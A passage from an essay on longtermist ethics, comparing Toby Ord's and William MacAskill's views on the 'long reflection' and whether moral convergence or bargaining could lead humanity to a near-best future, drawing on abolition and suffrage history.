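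Ord replied that this is almost exactly how he sees the long reflection. He thinks a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society has greatly improved values over thousands of years, and that humanity should let it continue, ideally for thousands more. He would be cautious about giving the process a formal structure, because the structure might become a trap. On this account, the long reflection is mostly undirected change with a ban on irreversible steps too early. It looks much less like a constitutional convention than MacAskill's model does.

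Ord's confidence depends on removing the traps first, while Wei Dai thinks humanity will be secure only when the correction is nearly complete. The history of reform partly supports both views, because societies have corrected terrible mistakes without a plan, but Afghanistan shows that a government can undo a correction within months.

MacAskill trusts the unaided process less. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future*, his summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, he writes that humanity is very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default and that people will have to try hard to bring one about. He and Fin Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, but they explain in Forethought's essay that a narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because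 engineers set out to build them. A near-best future may therefore depend on enough people discovering what is good and aiming for it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is right and act on it. If there are moral facts, they may be too strange to motivate anyone. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. In January 2026, Forethought published several papers by MacAskill on institutions for the arrival of AGI, including one on a global convention to govern it.

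The cases of abolition, suffrage and same-sex marriage cannot settle whether he is right, because a near-best future is a much higher standard than the end of a serious harm. People could agree that slavery was wrong without agreeing on what an ideal society would look like. The cases are better evidence about the alternative that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, in which only some people care about doing good, but those people bargain with everyone else. Britain banned the slave trade in much this way, when both parties found something to gain by helping a few committed opponents of the trade.

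Such bargains tend to leave out anyone with nothing to offer. British politicians agreed on votes for women in 1918 by excluding those under 30, and American suffragists sought Southern support in ways that harmed black women. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats, because a group that cares little about a disaster can demand large concessions for not causing one. If the seceding states had accepted Congress's 1861 offer to protect slavery, enslaved people would have borne the consequences.
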